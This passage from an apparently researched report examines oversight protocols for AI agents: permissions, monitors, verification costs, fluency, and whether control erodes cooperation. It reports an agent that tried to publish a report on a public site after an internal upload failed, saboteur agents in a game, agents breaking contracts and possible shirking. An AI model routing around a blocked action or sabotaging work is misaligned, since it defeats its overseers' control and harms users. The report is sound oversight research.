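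The clinic needs what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. One way to provide this is to make permissions depend on what has already happened. The clinic could withdraw the agent's access to email as soon as it opens a medical record, and have another agent, which never opens the records, arrange the appointments. This is separation of privilege again, and its drawback is that neither agent can email patients about their own results.

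Progent's results suggest that updating permissions during a task is worthwhile. When Sharma and colleagues stopped it from updating its rules, the weighted share of unneeded actions it allowed rose from 10% to 16%, while the share of needed actions it allowed hardly changed. They scored each action separately, so these results don't show that updated rules would catch a harmful combination of actions. Wu, Chen and colleagues likewise did not test Caper on harm spread over several innocent-looking commands.

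An agent may also reach a forbidden result by a different route. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this, but a rule against that one site would have left every other public site open. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about such decisions. It recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. A user could then refuse publication anywhere instead of refusing each site in turn.

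### Needed actions that nobody foresaw

Least privilege can cause harm even when it works as intended. For example, an agent that monitors a company's website might notice late at night that a faulty program is deleting customers' orders. The agent could stop the program, but nobody gave it permission to stop anything, so the company keeps losing data.

In tests by Sharma and colleagues, an agent completed far more tasks under a system that could revise its rules than under one that could not. AC4A writes its rules once, from the user's request and a description of the tools, before the agent has learned anything about the task. With AC4A, the agent completed 50.5% of tasks, down from 85.6%. Progent revises its rules as results arrive, and the agent completed as many tasks with it as without it. The two systems allowed nearly the same share of unneeded actions, so AC4A's refusals made it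 no safer than Progent. Rules can evidently adapt during a task without allowing many more unneeded actions, at least when a model writes them and nobody is trying to mislead it.

If a person is available, they can also supply the missing permission. The company could have the website agent wake an engineer, or it could give the agent a single emergency power, such as pausing a program without deleting it. A pause is easy to reverse, so an agent that misused this power would do limited damage. Some pauses could still be harmful, so the company would want a record of each one that the agent can't edit.

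### Limits that people switch off

Permission prompts can't protect users who turn them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts turned off entirely. As of June 2026, almost half of the people who used it from the command line had written a standing rule to approve certain commands. About 5% let the agent run any command. Another 43% let it run any program in a language such as Python, which is equivalent in practice because a program can do whatever a command can. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

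Of the 290 reports of damaged files, 80 involved actions that the agent's settings had approved automatically. Some of these users knew the risk and accepted it because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. They also stood to get more work done. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, Anthropic found that users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a shared program). Customers who adopt a new mode early may be more productive anyway, and the count doesn't measure the quality of the changes. But even half that gain would explain why people resent prompts.

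For this reason a stricter limit can be less safe. If a limit stops a share h of harmful actions but people switch it off in a share u of sessions, and harm is equally common in all sessions, the share it really stops is

h(1 − u)

A limit that would prevent 95% of harm prevents only about 71% if users turn it off in a quarter of sessions. A milder limit that prevents 80% when it is on, and that everyone leaves on, prevents more harm overall.

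People who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users, as The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the text of the study as republished by The Greek Courier, links the change to gradually growing trust and says it may also come partly from users adjusting the default settings to give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do. These users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This spares them the prompts but brings back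 the problems of monitoring, including harm that is over before anyone can interrupt it.

A tool that learned from its users' habits could make matters worse by no longer asking about a kind of command that someone has approved fifty times. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only show that the person was tired. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions stay within bounds, can be observed or can be reversed. Each of these would let a person answer fewer prompts without having to trust the agent more.

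## What the protocols cost in time and fluency

Every protocol requires somebody to wait, explain or repeat work. This takes time and can make the work less fluent. Fluency is how smoothly teammates coordinate the timing of their actions, as distinct from how much they produce. The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) quotes the definition by roboticist Guy Hoffman, who had in mind people who are used to a task and to each other. They time their actions precisely and change their plans as they go, often without saying much.

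Efficiency is how much a team produces for the time and effort it puts in. An agent that writes a report overnight while its owner sleeps may be very efficient, but the two aren't working at the same time, so their actions can't mesh. A team can also become more fluent without becoming more efficient. Hoffman, in *Human-Robot Teamwork*, found that people building something with a robot preferred it to act in anticipation, even though this caused errors and did not make the work more efficient.

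In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several colored cups, and the person had to work out which one to fetch the right ingredients. A direct reach could leave the person guessing until late in the movement. A reach that swung out to one side took a longer path but revealed the target sooner, and it made the collaboration more fluent. When the arm twisted about on its way to the cup, some people thought the robot was trying to deceive them, so the way a cooperative robot moves can evidently make it look like a defector.

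### Hoffman's four measures

Hoffman proposed four measures of fluency, each expressed as a share of the time that the whole task takes:

- Human idle time is the share during which the person is inactive.
- Robot idle time is the share during which the robot is inactive.
- Concurrent activity is the share during which both are active.
- Functional delay is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's. It is negative if the second partner starts early.

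Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to bring a board. The person takes hold of it 5 seconds later and spends 35 seconds fixing it in place. The task lasts 60 seconds, so human idle time is 42%, robot idle time is 67%, concurrent activity is zero and functional delay is 8%.

Hoffman tested the measures by showing people a simulation of a person and a robot taking turns. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) reports that human idle time and functional delay correlated significantly with how fluent the team seemed, while the other two measures did not. Viewers apparently found the team more fluent when the person had more idle time, perhaps because they saw it as a chance to rest. But elsewhere Weiss and colleagues write that Hoffman found no significant effect of idle time.

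They repeated the test with videos of a real robot and about 50 online viewers for each measure. Most ratings barely changed between videos. The clearest effect was that viewers agreed more strongly that the team "worked fluently together" when concurrent activity rose from 28% to 49% of the task. The time both partners were idle also fell in those videos, so either change could explain the result. Shorter functional delays improved only two of the eight ratings, and the evidence for both was weak. The videos may have differed too little for viewers to notice. Human idle time, for example, varied only between 73% and 86%.

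Participants gave a more straightforward answer in *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), where 24 people sorted materials with a robot. They found working at the same time as the robot more fluent than taking turns, mainly because they spent less time idle. Waiting probably makes a team feel less fluent, but none of the four measures is an established substitute for asking people. The questionnaire is not fully established either, as it meets only 6 of the HRI Scale Database's 13 guidelines for a sound scale.

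### Idle time away from the workbench

The measures work less well when the teammates don't share a physical task. Suppose a developer gives an agent a job that takes ten minutes, then spends five minutes reviewing the result. If the developer watches the agent work, human idle time is 67%. If the developer answers email instead, idle time is zero and concurrent activity is 67%, although the developer and the agent are no better coordinated.

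The time people spend working with AI agents can be difficult to track. METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, asked developers to record how long tasks took with and without AI. Some found this hard because they did unrelated work while waiting for an agent.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents about such waits. One said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour." Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, which sometimes worked but usually felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work, which could absorb them for longer than they intended. Anyone who switches also has to keep the agent in mind while doing the other work, because it may finish or need help at any moment.

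Pu and colleagues then built a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made and lets the user discuss ideas without affecting the agent's work. The 16 people who tested it switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but also reported a higher mental workload. Filling idle time therefore isn't always an improvement, even if it makes the measures look better.

### Four protocols and four coordination costs

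Klein and colleagues distinguish four coordination costs, which apply to both physical and office work. The entries below are inferred from how each protocol works, not measured.

| Protocol | Synchronization (waiting) | Communication (handoffs) | Redirection (changing course) | Diagnosis (finding the fault) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Higher: whoever needs the result waits for the check | Higher: the checker needs the original request and usable evidence | Lower if checks come early, because they stop work that is going wrong | Lower: a failed check shows which result is bad |
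| Replication and resampling | Higher: the comparison waits for the slowest answer | Higher for replication, since every worker needs a full briefing; low for resampling, which reuses one | Higher: a new plan makes every copy of the work out of date | Mixed: disagreement reveals a fault but not who is at fault |
| Trusted monitor | Low until an alarm, then work may stop while someone looks into it | Higher: the monitor has to understand the task | Lower: the monitor can interrupt a mistake as it happens | Mixed: a record shows who did what, but false alarms take time to investigate |
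| Restricted permissions | High for actions that need approval, none for those allowed in advance | Higher: someone writes the rules and explains each request | Higher: a new plan may need permissions that nobody has granted | Mixed: limits narrow the list of possible causes, but a refusal can itself cause a puzzling failure |

Even teams that trust each other make mistakes, and a check that finds one early may save more time than it takes. The waiting is harder to avoid. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that people can't hand tasks to a machine without "some coordination penalty," even when the machine works well. Protocols that guard against defection add to that penalty.

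### Shorthand, handoffs and changes of plan

The protocols can also make communication less fluent. Teams that know each other well use short coded messages, which outsiders can't check because they don't understand them. Klein and colleagues give the example of two authors who arrange a phone call by email. Neither mentions the paper they want to discuss, because their earlier messages have made it obvious. A monitor who joined that morning wouldn't know what the call was for. The two could write everything out for the monitor, but they would lose the time their common ground used to save.

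Silence from a teammate that may be defecting doesn't mean all is well, so people need regular updates with evidence behind them, which could add up to a lot of messages. In a small pilot study by Johnson and colleagues, 12 people in teams of various sizes searched simulated rooms for colored blocks and delivered them in a set order. About 60% of their communication was updates on their progress or on where things were, and that share grew as the tasks made them more dependent on each other.

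Verification also slows handoffs. A relay runner starts running before the baton arrives, and decides when to start by watching the incoming teammate for signs of fatigue. Klein and colleagues note that a coach who tried to call the exact moment would only confuse the runners. An official who inspected the baton between runners would make both stop. Similarly, an agent that writes a program's manual could start while another agent is still finishing the program, but it has to wait if the team lets it use only verified code.

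Protocols also make it harder to change a plan midway. Klein and colleagues point out that even the most detailed plan will need adjusting, and that experienced teams often see what to do next from the state of the work. Permissions based on the original plan may forbid the adjustment. When several workers replicate a task, they may each adapt sensibly but produce results that nobody can compare. Insisting on the original plan keeps the checks simple, but the plan may by then be wrong.

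### Time spent reviewing AI-written work

Most of the recent evidence on how long checking takes comes from software developers. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, using the same questions. In the second survey, 82% reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six development tasks on which they did not, on average, report spending less time.

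Surveys by companies that sell software tools give more dramatic results. ITPro reported that about 81% of respondents to a Harness survey said they spent more time in code reviews since adopting AI. It also reported a Sonar survey that found AI-generated code typically takes longer to review than human-written code. Both companies benefit if customers think reviewing is a problem.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 412 employees of JetBrains, which makes developer tools. Of the 299 who answered a question about their colleagues' work, 55% had handled material they suspected was AI-generated, spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among others. Some of the effort therefore falls on people other than the one who used the agent.

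In the same survey, technical staff reported that coding agents had saved them a median of 10 hours in the past week. The question covered only their own use, so it left out hours spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. When asked what had lost them time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer described wrong or poor output, and 18% described verifying it. People also judge their own savings badly. Agarwal and colleagues cite a trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI but thought they had been faster.

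METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed its data on 246 tasks by 16 developers. With AI, developers spent an average of 5.2 more minutes fixing their work after a review, but the plausible range runs from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more. The AI tools in that trial are now old. In METR's follow-up, developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI. This figure is uncertain too, partly because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

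Project records show how many comments and rounds a review took, but not how many minutes people spent on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were generally merged faster than people's and drew more comments, though both differences were negligible in size. The agents' pull requests also changed fewer lines on average, which may explain some of the speed.

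Another explanation is that many of these changes get little or no review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, although someone may have read them without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among projects with agents' pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026.

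The surveys and the records may both be right. If agents produce many more changes, people can spend more hours reviewing in total while each change gets less attention. A shorter time to merge therefore doesn't show that checking has become easier.

### When a check is worth the time

Whether a team should spend this time depends on how often results are bad and how much damage they do. Suppose that each unnoticed bad result costs 120 minutes. A check takes 6 minutes and catches 90% of bad results, and redoing a caught result takes 20 minutes. If d is the share of results that are bad, the average cost per task without checks is

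120d

With a check on every task, the team always spends 6 minutes. It also redoes the bad results that it catches and suffers from those that it misses, so the average cost is

6 + d(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 120) = 6 + 30d

The two are equal when 90d = 6, so checking saves time if more than 6.7% of results are bad. At 2%, checking would raise the average time lost per task from 2.4 minutes to 6.6, while at 20% it would cut it from 24 minutes to 12.

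In general, if a check takes k minutes and catches a share h of bad results, an unnoticed one costs L and redoing one costs r, checking pays when

d > k / (h(L − r))

Whether checking saves time depends heavily on the size of the possible loss, and also on the quality of the check. If an unnoticed bad result wastes 5,000 minutes, checking saves time on average when more than about 0.13% of results, or one in 750, are bad. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A check that weak would save time in the original example only if more than 44% of results were bad.

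The same formula can also account for lost fluency. If each check interrupts the reviewer's other work, and getting back into that work takes 10 minutes, the check takes 16 minutes in total. The threshold then rises from 6.7% to 17.8%.

A compromise, such as checking half of the results, may seem sensible when d is close to the threshold. But if the team checks a share s of tasks at random, the average cost is

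120d + s(6 − 90d)

This is linear in s, so checking either everything or nothing always takes the least time. At exactly 6.7%, every share takes the same time. Partial checking is best only if the checks do something besides catching errors in the tasks they cover.

Random checks might deter bad work. If checking one task in ten made an agent reduce its bad results from 10% to 1%, the average time lost would fall from 12 minutes to about 1.7. Fining contractors after random checks relies on the same reasoning, which holds only if the worker responds to the threat.

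The team can also learn from checks how reliable an agent is. Suppose a new agent is equally likely to produce bad results 2% or 20% of the time. If the team never learned which rate was right, it would do best to check everything, at an average of 9.3 minutes per task. If it knew, it would check only if the rate were 20%, and the average would be 7.2 minutes. Checking the first 50 tasks would usually be enough to tell, because the team would catch about one bad result at the 2% rate and nine at the 20% rate. It should still check occasionally after that, since the agent's behavior may change.

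The team can instead aim its checks at riskier tasks. Suppose that a fifth of tasks have a 20% chance of going wrong and the rest have a 1% chance. The team loses an average of 5.8 minutes per task if it checks nothing, 7.4 if it checks everything, and 3.4 if it checks only the risky fifth.

The team has to recognize risky tasks in advance. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) tries to predict which agent-written changes will need the most review, using features such as their size and the types of file they touch. Larger changes attracted more reviews and comments, but the attention a change gets from reviewers isn't the same as how likely it is to be harmful. A defector could also learn to keep its changes small. It is safer to judge tasks by the damage they could do, because a payment, for example, is risky whatever the agent intends.

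### Checks before and after an action

The timing of a check affects how long everyone else waits, though the example treats a check as taking the same time whenever it happens. Suppose an agent needs approval for each of 20 actions. Each approval takes a person one minute, but the person is usually busy and answers ten minutes after the request. The approvals take 20 minutes of attention but delay the task by 200 minutes. A single 20-minute review at the end takes the same amount of attention and lets the agent work without stopping.

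If the agent went wrong at the third action, however, a review at the end would come after 17 more actions based on the mistake. It would also be useless if one of the actions had sent the company's money to a stranger. Klein and colleagues mention surgery, where removed tissue cannot be put back. Checking afterward keeps the work flowing, but it suits only work that somebody can undo. Even reversible work becomes harder to undo as others build on it. A programmer can remove a faulty change in a minute on the day it appears, but perhaps not a month later, when ten other changes depend on it.

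*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers talked more about reviewing agents' work afterward than about any other kind of oversight. Some also watched agents as they worked and paused them to correct mistakes, but quick scans of long tasks missed subtle errors. Developers therefore split large tasks into smaller ones whose results they could test along the way. This limits how much work a mistake can spoil but requires more handoffs.

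Pull requests are another compromise. The agent writes freely in its own copy of the program, and only the merge into the shared copy has to wait for a person's review. The same arrangement works for an agent that drafts letters or prepares payments, as long as it can't send them itself. It breaks down when the agent's next task depends on work awaiting review, because the agent then has to wait or build on work the reviewer may reject.

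### Keeping workers apart

A team can avoid much of this waiting by giving each worker a separate part of the job. This loses very little in some work, such as searching for security flaws, where an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's search. Anthropic compared two ways of using agents to find security flaws in open-source software. In one, agents worked alone on assigned sections. In the other, 45 agents chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. The coordinated group built on Mythos Preview found far more flaws in total, but it also ran longer and searched more widely. Within the sections assigned to the solitary agents, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws for the same amount of computing.

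Building a program together is harder, because each part has to fit the others. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. All of the games were bad, and it made little difference whether a group had to organize itself, had prescribed roles or had a chief executive who gave out assignments.

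Anthropic compared how the models coordinated by measuring what share of each group's proposed changes reached the final program and how much of the code in an agent's files other agents had written. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned those changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged a high proportion of their work, though Anthropic describes code sharing as low for all the models, including Sonnet 5.

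Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly learned to stay out of each other's way, though their merged work alone would suggest that they had learned to cooperate. Working separately helps when a teammate may defect, because an agent that never touches its neighbors' files can't easily damage them, and if something breaks, everyone knows whose file it is in. But agents that divide a game into private files are working in parallel. They reduce the team's exposure by no longer depending on each other, and that dependence is what made the activity joint.

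The experiment doesn't show that separation made the games worse, because the group that shared the most also produced a bad one. A different test by Anthropic shows more directly what a team can lose when information is divided among its members. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favored the right one. They could discuss the choice before voting. Groups based on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups based on other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

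Least privilege creates the same situation when it gives each agent only the records it needs for its own part of a job. If a clinic's booking agent can't see medical records, it may give a routine appointment to a patient whose test results call for an urgent one.

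## Whether suspicion itself damages cooperation

A team can also lose information that nobody withholds, because the members who hear it don't believe it. Distrust could cause this loss even if checks took no time. It could also lead a partner who was willing to help to contribute less after noticing that someone is controlling it. These two effects need separate evidence because either can occur without the other.

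### Whether to believe a lone voice

Anthropic's experiment with four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate, rewards skepticism. The researchers compared the agent's route choices with two fixed policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored a scout as soon as it had contradicted two others. The difference between the two policies' scores is how much an agent could gain by working out whom to disbelieve, and newer models achieved more of that gain than older ones.

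The same caution can lead a group to the wrong answer in the hidden-fact experiment, where the facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong choice. To choose correctly, a group had to give weight to facts that only one member could report. Across 400 episodes with each model, Anthropic found that groups based on Mythos 5 were usually right, while groups based on the other models were right less than half the time.

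If every agent discounted what one teammate says when the others seem to disagree, the rule would throw out the lies among the scouts, but also the facts that should have decided the vote in the hidden-fact groups. A looser rule would let in both the facts and the lies. Anthropic therefore argues that making all agents more or less skeptical across the board can't fix both problems. Human institutions are more selective. For example, a court discounts testimony from someone with an interest in the case but protects a lone witness.

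An agent could also be more selective by checking whether a lone report conflicts with what others observed or only with what they concluded. The lying scout gives a different speed for a road that other scouts can also see. If only one team member knows that a job candidate invented a reference, reporting it contradicts only the conclusion the others reached without that fact. The team can phone the referee instead of debating whether to trust the speaker. This doesn't help against a liar who invents facts that nobody else can check.

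The hidden-fact results are weak evidence that distrust was to blame. An agent that held a decisive fact may never have mentioned it, or may have stopped pressing it once the others agreed with each other. Human groups fail in both ways too. To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers would have to tell some groups that a member might be lying, tell other groups nothing, and compare their votes.

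### A hunt for saboteurs

Agents that expect sabotage can find it where there is none. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game that AI Digest held in 2026 in its AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a group chat and work toward a common goal. Twelve agents had to build a role-playing game together. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 spent the day trying to slip references to eggs into the role-playing game. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote out a suspect until the next day.

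Technical problems kept GPT-5 rather quiet on the first day, which made the other agents wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was so sure of GPT-5's guilt that it claimed to see the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. All the other agents went along with this, and GPT-5 apologized. GPT-5 was not a saboteur, and the team lost its help for the rest of the day. Weaker models also made mistakes, such as fumbling a code review, that more capable agents could take for sabotage.

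The agents had little reason to be so confident. With a six-sided die, the odds that any one agent was a saboteur on a given day were 1 to 5. Even if saboteurs were twice as likely as innocent agents to be quiet, being quiet would raise those odds only to 2 to 5, a probability of 29%. A team that voted out agents for being quiet would therefore remove an innocent one about seven times in ten.

The rules of the game encouraged suspicion, and AI Digest ran no comparison team without saboteurs, so this one case doesn't show how often agents would make false accusations in ordinary work. But in Anthropic's experiment, agents mistook conflicting instructions for sabotage without any such encouragement.

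### The hidden costs of control

The claim that control discourages willing partners comes mainly from experimental economics. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had people play a game in pairs. In the main version, one person, the agent, starts with 120 points, and the other, the principal, starts with none. The agent chooses how many points to give the principal, who receives double that number. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either require at least 10 points or leave the amount open.

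Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and the principal ended up worse off on average. Most of those who reacted badly said that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. If people cared only about points, the minimum could only have helped the principal, because it stops selfish agents from giving nothing and still allows an agent who would have given 30 points to give 30.

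Whether a minimum pays depends on how many partners are selfish. Suppose that a share p of agents would give nothing unless forced, and that the rest react to a minimum of m points by giving r points less than they otherwise would. The minimum pays if pm is greater than (1 − p)r, or

p > r / (m + r)

If generous agents respond to a required minimum of 10 points by cutting their gifts by 10, the minimum benefits the principal only when more than half of agents are selfish. If they cut their gifts by 3, that threshold falls to 23%. A weak minimum can be the worst choice, since it may offend generous partners while getting little from selfish ones. Consistent with this, Falk and Kosfeld found that the principal's payoff neither rose nor fell steadily as control increased.

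### When the reaction weakens

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner later repeated the study four times in *Hidden costs of control* (2012). They largely confirmed that people react badly to control, but the reaction was usually too small to undo the benefit of the minimum.

Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, studied what makes people accept a minimum. They first repeated the 10-point version with students in Mannheim, who stated what they would give with and without the minimum. About 37% gave less with the minimum, and 18% cut their gift by 10 points or more. The principals lost about 7 points on average because of this reaction.

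Schnedler and Vadovic (2011) then changed the game in two ways. In one version, the principal had an even chance of facing a computer program that always gave as little as the rules allowed. The principal had to decide whether to impose the minimum without knowing which partner it would bind, so a human agent had less reason to take it personally. The other version kept the same possible payoffs but described them differently. The principal started with 20 points, which the agent could take unless the principal imposed the minimum. The hidden costs of control were significantly lower in both versions. They conclude that fewer people react badly to control if it prevents selfishness or theft.

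Their explanation is that people feel guilty about giving less than the other player expects. In their model, the agent loses one point for each point given, and feels guilt equivalent to losing 2θ points for each point short of the expected gift, where θ measures how prone the agent is to guilt. If θ is at least 1/2, the agent never gains by falling short, so the agent gives whatever the principal seems to expect. An agent who is singled out for a minimum of 10 has reason to think the principal expects about 10. An honest agent has no reason to think this when the minimum is meant to stop thieves, and so gives as much as before.

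Other forms of control may do more lasting damage. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight experiments in which an employer offers a fixed wage and asks for a level of effort between 1 and 20. A worker who accepts the wage can then choose any level. Each extra unit of effort costs the worker 7 and earns the employer 35, so their combined earnings are highest at level 20, but a selfish worker would choose level 1.

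In some versions, the employer could add a fine for falling short of the requested effort or a bonus for reaching it. The largest fine or bonus was 80, so a selfish worker would go as high as effort level 12, which cost 77. Higher effort required goodwill. When the fine or bonus was large enough to enforce the requested effort, workers did no more than was requested. They also cooperated less after the researchers removed the fines and bonuses, and this effect was strongest in pairs who kept working together.

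Most of the decline came from employers offering lower wages rather than from how workers responded to a given wage. This matters for teams with AI agents because checks could make an agent's work worse even if the agent doesn't react to them. A manager who relies on checks may give less careful instructions, just as these employers offered less pay, and the agent's work would then suffer.

### Monitoring at work

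Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, though it was associated with more stress. Their result doesn't show that monitored people work less, as many players did in the laboratory. An average can also hide workplaces where monitoring helps. *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies of employees, found that call quality was better when assessments were more frequent. Frequent assessments may have given those workers more feedback as well as more scrutiny.

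How a company monitors people also seems to matter. In an earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. Ethical Systems' research summary, *Workplace Surveillance*, adds that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when companies use it to punish, and is associated with worse outcomes when it is continuous or unpredictable. Much of this evidence is correlational, and companies may monitor people most closely where morale is already poor.

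The finding about unpredictability complicates spot checks, which work only if nobody knows which results will be checked. A company can still announce how many results it checks and what happens when one fails. Workers would then know what to expect overall, though not whether any particular job will be checked.

### Whether AI agents hold back when controlled

An AI agent would respond as Falk and Kosfeld's players did only if it noticed the control, interpreted it as distrust and did less as a result.

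Agents can notice some controls. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, gives the agent a reason when it blocks an action. Other controls are hard to notice, because an agent can't tell from its task that a second agent has received the same one, or from its own files that a monitor is keeping a record elsewhere. Permissions and approvals are therefore the most likely to provoke a reaction, if agents react at all.

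There is less evidence on how agents interpret control. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which Imas ran with Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C" on a four-person team whose job was to summarize a technical document. For half of the workers, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The experiment also varied how polite the manager was, how fair the pay was and whether low performers faced replacement.

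Afterward, the agents filled in a survey about their political attitudes. Agents that had faced repeated rejections expressed 2% to 5% more doubt, on a seven-point scale, about the legitimacy of the system they worked in. A curt manager or unequal pay made no big difference. If agents respond to control at all, these results suggest that arbitrary refusals matter more than signs of disrespect. A permission system that keeps blocking an agent without giving reasons would resemble the rejections most closely. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. Notes by agents that had done repetitive work shifted the copies' attitudes, even when the copies' own work was light.

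A commenter on the experiment argued that the models had recognized the pattern of a frustrated worker under a bad manager and continued it. This may well be right, but the models could still have been reacting to distrust. A model that has learned from human writing how people react to distrust could imitate that behavior without feeling anything. Some of the agents also showed signs of knowing that they were in a study, which makes their answers a poorer guide to how agents behave at work.

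Imas suggests that agents may be more likely to shirk or sabotage tasks if they consider a system unfair, but the experiment measured what the agents said, not how hard they worked.

Other experiments have measured costly effort, though in response to payoffs instead of control. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave agents a choice between answering a question for a reward of 0.35 and paying a fee k to discover a danger facing a teammate. In one part of the study, where the teammate followed a script, discovering the danger was worth 1 to the team in total, and the agent received a share α of this. Helping was therefore good for the team at every fee tested, but it benefited the agent only if

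α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, for example, the agent needed a share of more than 45% to benefit from helping. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when its share was just above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Almost all of the models' answers showed that they understood which choice left them better off, so the agents that helped at a loss were not simply miscalculating.

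These results don't suggest that cooperation depends on a fragile goodwill that control would destroy. A model like Sol might work harder if a check penalized neglect, while one like Fable 5 might help regardless. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) likewise found that agents broke contracts when it suited them, and concluded that they will need real institutional incentives to comply reliably.

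None of these studies compared how hard agents work with and without knowing about a check. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) varies the strength of verification but does not model how an agent might change its strategy in response. There is very little evidence for or against hidden costs of control with AI agents. A team could look for them by giving fresh copies of an agent the same jobs, telling only half that their work will be checked, and secretly grading everything. Economists can't do this as cleanly with people, because people remember the previous round.

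### When the checks also catch people

The human evidence applies directly to the people on a mixed team. If a company requires a second signature on every payment because it doubts its AI agent, its accountants need second signatures too. An accountant who used to stay late to investigate a suspicious invoice may now leave it to the second signer.

The company could exempt its staff, but then an agent could get around the rule by persuading an accountant to submit a payment on its behalf. Exemptions also require someone to decide who is trustworthy. In Schnedler and Vadovic's version with the computer program, people reacted less to a minimum that might equally have restricted a selfish program. An accountant may likewise accept a second signature more readily if everyone knows it is there partly because of the agent. The comparison is loose, since the human players never worked alongside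 the program and each made only one decision.

### Rules that apply to everyone

Defenders of checks can reply that a rule need not express distrust if it applies to everyone, is known in advance and fits the stakes. If a company required two signatures on any payment over $1,000, whoever prepared it, a long-serving accountant would learn nothing from the rule about what the company thinks of her. Schnedler and Vadovic quote a similar justification from Verizon's 2001 code of conduct, which described searches and monitoring as a general policy to protect employees and company assets.

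Their experiments support two parts of the reply, because people reacted less to control when it was not aimed only at them and when it protected something the principal already had. The field evidence on transparent monitoring supports the part about notice, at least for attitudes.

Announcing the terms in advance is not enough to preserve goodwill. In experiments by Gächter and colleagues, employers stated every fine and bonus in the contract before the worker accepted it, and goodwill still declined. Each employer chose the terms for a particular worker, however, so the experiments don't show whether a fine that applied equally to everyone would have done less damage. A general rule also doesn't stop a manager from putting less into the work once the checks are in place.

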